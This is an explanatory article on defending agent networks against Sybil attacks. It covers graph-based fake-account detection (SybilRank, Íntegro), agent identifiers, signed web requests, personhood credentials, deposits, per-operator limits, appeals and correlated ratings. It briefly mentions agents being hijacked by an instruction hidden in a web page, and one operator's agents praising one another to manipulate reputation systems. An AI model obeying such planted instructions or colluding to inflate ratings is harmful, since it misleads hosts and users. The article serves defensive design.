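|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 33 | 20 | 6.7 |
| B | 3 | 36 | 21 | 24 | 8.0 |
| C | 3 | 36 | 21 | 24 | 8.0 |
| D | 4 | 36 | 24 | 28 | 7.0 |
| X | 3 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Y | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The fake accounts rank clearly last. The program stops early because, if it kept going, every account would approach 5.4 units per friend and the difference would disappear.

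The method relies on fakes having few friends among real accounts. If each of the three fakes had befriended two of B, C and D, the fakes would end with 3.2 units per friend, and A, a real account, would have only 2.9. Cao and colleagues proved that the number of fakes ranked above real accounts grows at most in proportion to the number of friendships between the two groups times the logarithm of the network's size. They assumed that real accounts are well connected and that fakes befriend them at random.

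### Two trials on Tuenti

Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, using data on 11 million accounts from August 2011. They inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, and all of them were fake. Samples from higher in the ranking suggested that about 90 percent of the lowest 200,000 were fake, compared with about 5 percent of the accounts that users reported. Staff could check those 200,000 in about 570 hours, while finding as many fakes through user reports would have taken about 10,300 hours.

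Above the lowest 200,000 accounts, the share of fakes fell to about 50 percent and then 10 percent, because some fakes had befriended many real users. Tuenti didn't let the researchers publish how many fakes the program missed. The trial also left out very new accounts, which have few friends whether they are real or not. People could join Tuenti only by invitation, which probably made fakes easier to find than on an open site.

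*Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) reports worse results for SybilRank on Tuenti data from February 2014, where only 43 percent of the 20,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake. Tuenti had adopted SybilRank by then, so it may already have removed the fakes with few friends. Many of the remaining fakes had over 300 friends, while the average user had 254. Attackers could buy connections to 1,000 users for $26 or less.

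Íntegro, a program built by Boshmaf and colleagues, first predicts which real users are likely to accept friend requests from fake accounts, then gives those users' friendships less weight. Of the 20,000 accounts it ranked lowest, 95 percent were fake. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes another approach, at Facebook, which examines how people respond to a new account's friend requests. That approach had an AUROC above 0.9 on accounts that had sent only a few requests.

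### Would SybilRank work on agents?

That depends on what counts as a link. Following another account takes an agent no effort, and agents may follow almost anyone if their instructions encourage it. Íntegro's correction would then help little, because it relies on some honest accounts being choosier than others. Bots can also learn to build convincing networks. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) trained language-model bots to choose their own connections, and the network they formed closely resembled a human one. The result doesn't show that these bots could befriend many honest accounts, but bots that choose contacts as people do would presumably try.

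Completed sales or repeated paid work would make better links because the other party has to give up something of value. An operator could trade between its own accounts, but that would only link those accounts to one another. In Cao and colleagues' simulations, dense links among fakes made SybilRank more accurate. But honest agents that had just joined would have few such links. The Tuenti trial left out all newcomers, which a network of short-lived agents can't do.

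On Tuenti, "fake" meant an account without a real person behind it, but on an agent network it would mean an extra account run by an operator who already has one. The host would need seed accounts whose operators it had verified, so SybilRank could extend a system of identity checks but not replace it. No one appears to have published a test of SybilRank on an agent network.

### Five ways to tie agents to someone

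| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open | Who could provide it | Cost in privacy and openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier tied to an operator | Which agent acted and who answers for it | Whether the agent is safe or someone has hijacked it | The company running the agent, or a registrar | Leaks could expose users, and people who run their own agents may lose access |
| Signed web traffic | Which service sent a request | Which user was behind it, and why | Any service with a web domain | Little privacy cost, but sites may favor large, familiar services |
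| Personhood credential | A distinct person stands behind an account | What the agent does, and whether the person has lent the credential to someone | A government or another body that can check people | Somebody must check identities, and people without documents may be excluded |
| Deposit | The operator has money at risk | Who the operator is | The host or a payment company | Little personal data, but a barrier to poorer operators |
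| Limit per operator | Nothing, but it caps the damage | Who the operator is, which the host must already know | The host | Large honest fleets may hit the limit |

#### Identifiers

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the company that runs the agent for the user). *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an identifier to each instance, such as a single chat session. The identifier could come with a record of past incidents and links to any agents that created the instance or that it created. If an agent set up ten others to make scam calls, investigators could follow these links from any of the callers back to the first agent and its user.

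For an agent's identifier to work, attackers must not be able to alter it in transit, invent one in someone else's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Existing encryption and digital signatures offer ways to prevent all three, but they don't guarantee that the information in the identifier is true. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than others.

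They also point out that the operator's name doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could keep it and release it for legal action, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Even so, a leak could expose whistleblowers or show attackers which agents are worth targeting.

In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale. Companies can now buy identity systems for their own agents, such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists several of these products but concludes they don't settle who is legally responsible for what an agent does.

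#### Signed traffic

Signing is further along on the open web. In the Web Bot Auth protocol, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, an agent service signs each request with a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own domain. A website fetches the public key to check that the request came from that service.

The protocol isn't yet a standard. *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), from the internet standards body IETF, was still a draft in September. According to the security company DataDome, Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around October 12, but few carried a signature by the end of that month (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*). Some agents will also escape the system because they work inside a customer's own browser. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent* that a website may be unable to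 tell them apart from the customer.

A signature also doesn't reveal who gave the agent its instructions. *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), from the web traffic company Cloudflare, explains that a site sees only the agent service, not the user behind it. If one user sends spam, the site may have to block the service's other users too. A newer option is a Hashed User ID, a scrambled code that lets a site act against a single account (Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). The blocked user could open another account with the service, so the code's usefulness depends on the service's own checks. If a service gave every site the same code, sites could also combine their records and track a user across the web.

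#### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential would show that an account belongs to a distinct person without naming that person. It is the most direct answer to Douceur, but the issuer has to make sure nobody gets two. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for this and that in practice it takes manual or in-person checks. The issuer also has to find and cancel lost or stolen credentials.

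*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system, built by China as national infrastructure, that checks a person's identity once and links each of that person's agents to it separately, so that someone is accountable for every agent without being publicly identifiable. Separate links protect privacy but can make Sybil accounts harder to notice. A forum needs to know when ten agents belong to one person, even if it never learns who that is. One solution would be to give each person a code that stays the same within a forum but differs between forums.

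#### Deposits

An operator could put down a deposit for each agent and lose it if the agent breaks the rules. To deter abuse, the deposit multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed the gain. If an agent can earn its operator $10 from spam and the host catches 80 percent of spammers, the deposit must be more than $12.50. If the host catches only 10 percent, it must be more than $100, which few hobbyists would pay. Deposits therefore work best where detection is already good.

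The host also has to hold the deposit while the agent is active and for some time afterwards. Otherwise an operator could reuse it for one agent after another, much as Douceur's attacker reuses a computer.

Charging for access is simpler than imposing penalties because it doesn't depend on catching anyone. In August 2026 Cloudflare announced wallets that let agents pay for what they access, with identification optional (Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). Small charges would discourage mass spam but not an operator that expects to earn more than it pays. No one seems to have published a trial of deposits that agents' operators can lose.

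#### Limits per operator

Moltbook shows why rate limits should apply to operators rather than agents. According to Li, it opened with no rate limits and no way to detect one account running hundreds of agents. A limit of 50 posts a day per agent would still have let an owner with 88 agents, the average in the leaked database, post 4,400 times a day.

Hosts can also use rate limits to encourage identification. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest that agents without an identifier should still have access to services, but at a lower rate. This would let people who run their own agents keep using those services without an identifier.

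### Whom should a host punish?

Banning an agent does little if its operator can start a copy with the same instructions. Suppose an operator runs 500 spam agents, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being caught by the host each day. If the host bans only the agents it catches, the operator loses about five a day and can replace them for pennies. If it instead bans the operator as soon as it catches one agent, the operator has about a 0.7 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of surviving the first day.

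The same arithmetic applies to honest operators. If the detector wrongly flags one honest agent in 10,000 each day, a company with 500 honest agents has about a 5 percent chance each day of being banned. If the host instead waited for three flags in one day, it would still have about an 88 percent chance of catching the spammer on the first day, and the honest company's daily risk would fall to about one in 50,000.

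That calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent. If all 500 honest agents run on the same model, one quirk of that model could cause the detector to flag dozens of them at once. So before banning an operator, a host should check whether the detector is also flagging unrelated agents on the same model.

An agent's name in a log is not enough to identify its operator. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical intrusion by an agent that calls itself "Claude 6.1-Agent". The name doesn't show that Anthropic, which makes Claude, ordered the intrusion. A customer may have sent the agent, or an attacker could have typed the name.

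When the host can't identify the operator, it can turn to the model's provider. Providers can read prompts and close accounts, as OpenAI did with the propagandists who used ChatGPT. But an operator can move to another provider or to an open-weight model that no provider controls. The host can then restrict what unidentified agents may do, or ask the company that rents out the computers or handles the payments to act.

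The host could also block a whole model, but this punishes mostly innocent people. If 4,000 agents on a forum run on one model and 40 of them are harmful, banning the model removes 3,960 harmless agents, while the operators of the other 40 can switch models. Changing the shared framework is a better response when the harm is accidental. Moltbook, for example, could change how its agents behaved by editing the checklist they downloaded, although an operator who means harm can ignore such a change.

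### Stolen agents and appeals

An agent's identifier points to its owner even when somebody else controls the agent. An attacker may have stolen the key that signs the agent's requests, or hidden an instruction in a web page the agent read. In the second case, every signature would be genuine. Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that relying too much on identifiers could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to defend themselves, and recommend that investigators never treat an identifier as conclusive.

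A host could suspend the agent immediately, since the damage is the same whoever controls it, and notify the owner. If the owner can show that someone hijacked the agent, the host could cancel the old key and issue a new one. It would take the deposit or ban the owner only if the owner had meant harm or been careless.

Owners need records to appeal successfully. Loosemore proposes that services check what the user authorized before an agent does anything important, then issue a receipt that lets the user see and challenge what the agent did. He also proposes spending caps and a way to undo actions, which would protect people even from agents that have no identification. But agents can write appeals as easily as spam, so a host would probably have to limit appeals per operator or charge a small fee that it refunds when an appeal succeeds.

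### Disclosure and registration rules

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which was due to apply from August 2026, requires AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. This addresses the old problem of bots posing as people, but it doesn't require an agent to say who owns it or to disclose anything to other agents.

Registration is at an earlier stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that a 2026 guide from China's internet regulator calls for a central platform where anyone dealing with an agent could look up its developer, capabilities and certification. Singapore's framework for companies recommends managing agents' identities to establish who is accountable for each one. The United States has started an initiative on agent standards. None of these is a general legal duty to register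 agents. Such a duty would mostly bind honest operators, unless services refused to deal with unregistered agents.

### Can agents rate one another?

Ratings could spare a host from judging every agent itself. But one operator could register many agents and have them praise one another, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes as a way of manipulating reputation systems. Ratings can also mislead even when every rater is honest and has a different owner.

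Crowds are useful because different people make different mistakes. If 101 raters each have a 60 percent chance of being right and judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If all 101 run on the same model and always agree, the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time. If they run on three models that err independently and each model gets an equal vote, the figure is about 65 percent. Real agents would fall between these extremes, since copies of a model don't always agree and different models share some errors.

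Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, tested the problem with more than 20,000 calls to a language model. The model wrote reports on the evidence in made-up documents, and a program combined the reports as if they were independent. With one report, the program's estimated range contained the true value 94 percent of the time. With 32 reports on the same evidence, this fell to 26 percent, because the range had become far too narrow. The errors in repeated reports had a correlation of about 0.72.

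A standard approximation shows how little the extra reports add. With m reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ,

equivalent number of independent reports = m / (1 + ρ × (m − 1)).

If the correlation between reports is 0.72, 32 reports count as 32 / (1 + 0.72 × 31), or about 1.4, independent reports. A million reports with the same correlation would also count as about 1.4.

Removing similar reports doesn't solve the problem. Bara tested a program that estimates the number of separate sources by grouping similar reports. Its estimate shifted by 1.4 groups on average when the reports presented the evidence differently, but by only 0.04 when the true number of sources changed fourfold. Bara also proved that no method can reliably tell from the reports alone whether they repeat one piece of evidence or confirm it independently.

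The scoring method behind Community Notes might help somewhat, because it could treat the users of one model as a single group and require support from other groups. But it would miss errors that all the models share, and apparently no one has published a test of it with agents as raters.

Evidence from more separate sources helps even if the model stays the same. When Bara kept the number of reports fixed and increased the number of separate sources from 1 to 16, the overconfidence disappeared. In a market, ratings from agents that each bought something from a seller are therefore much better evidence than ratings from agents that all read the same product page. The host would still have to count purchases by one operator's agents together, or a seller could use its own agents to buy its goods and rate them highly.
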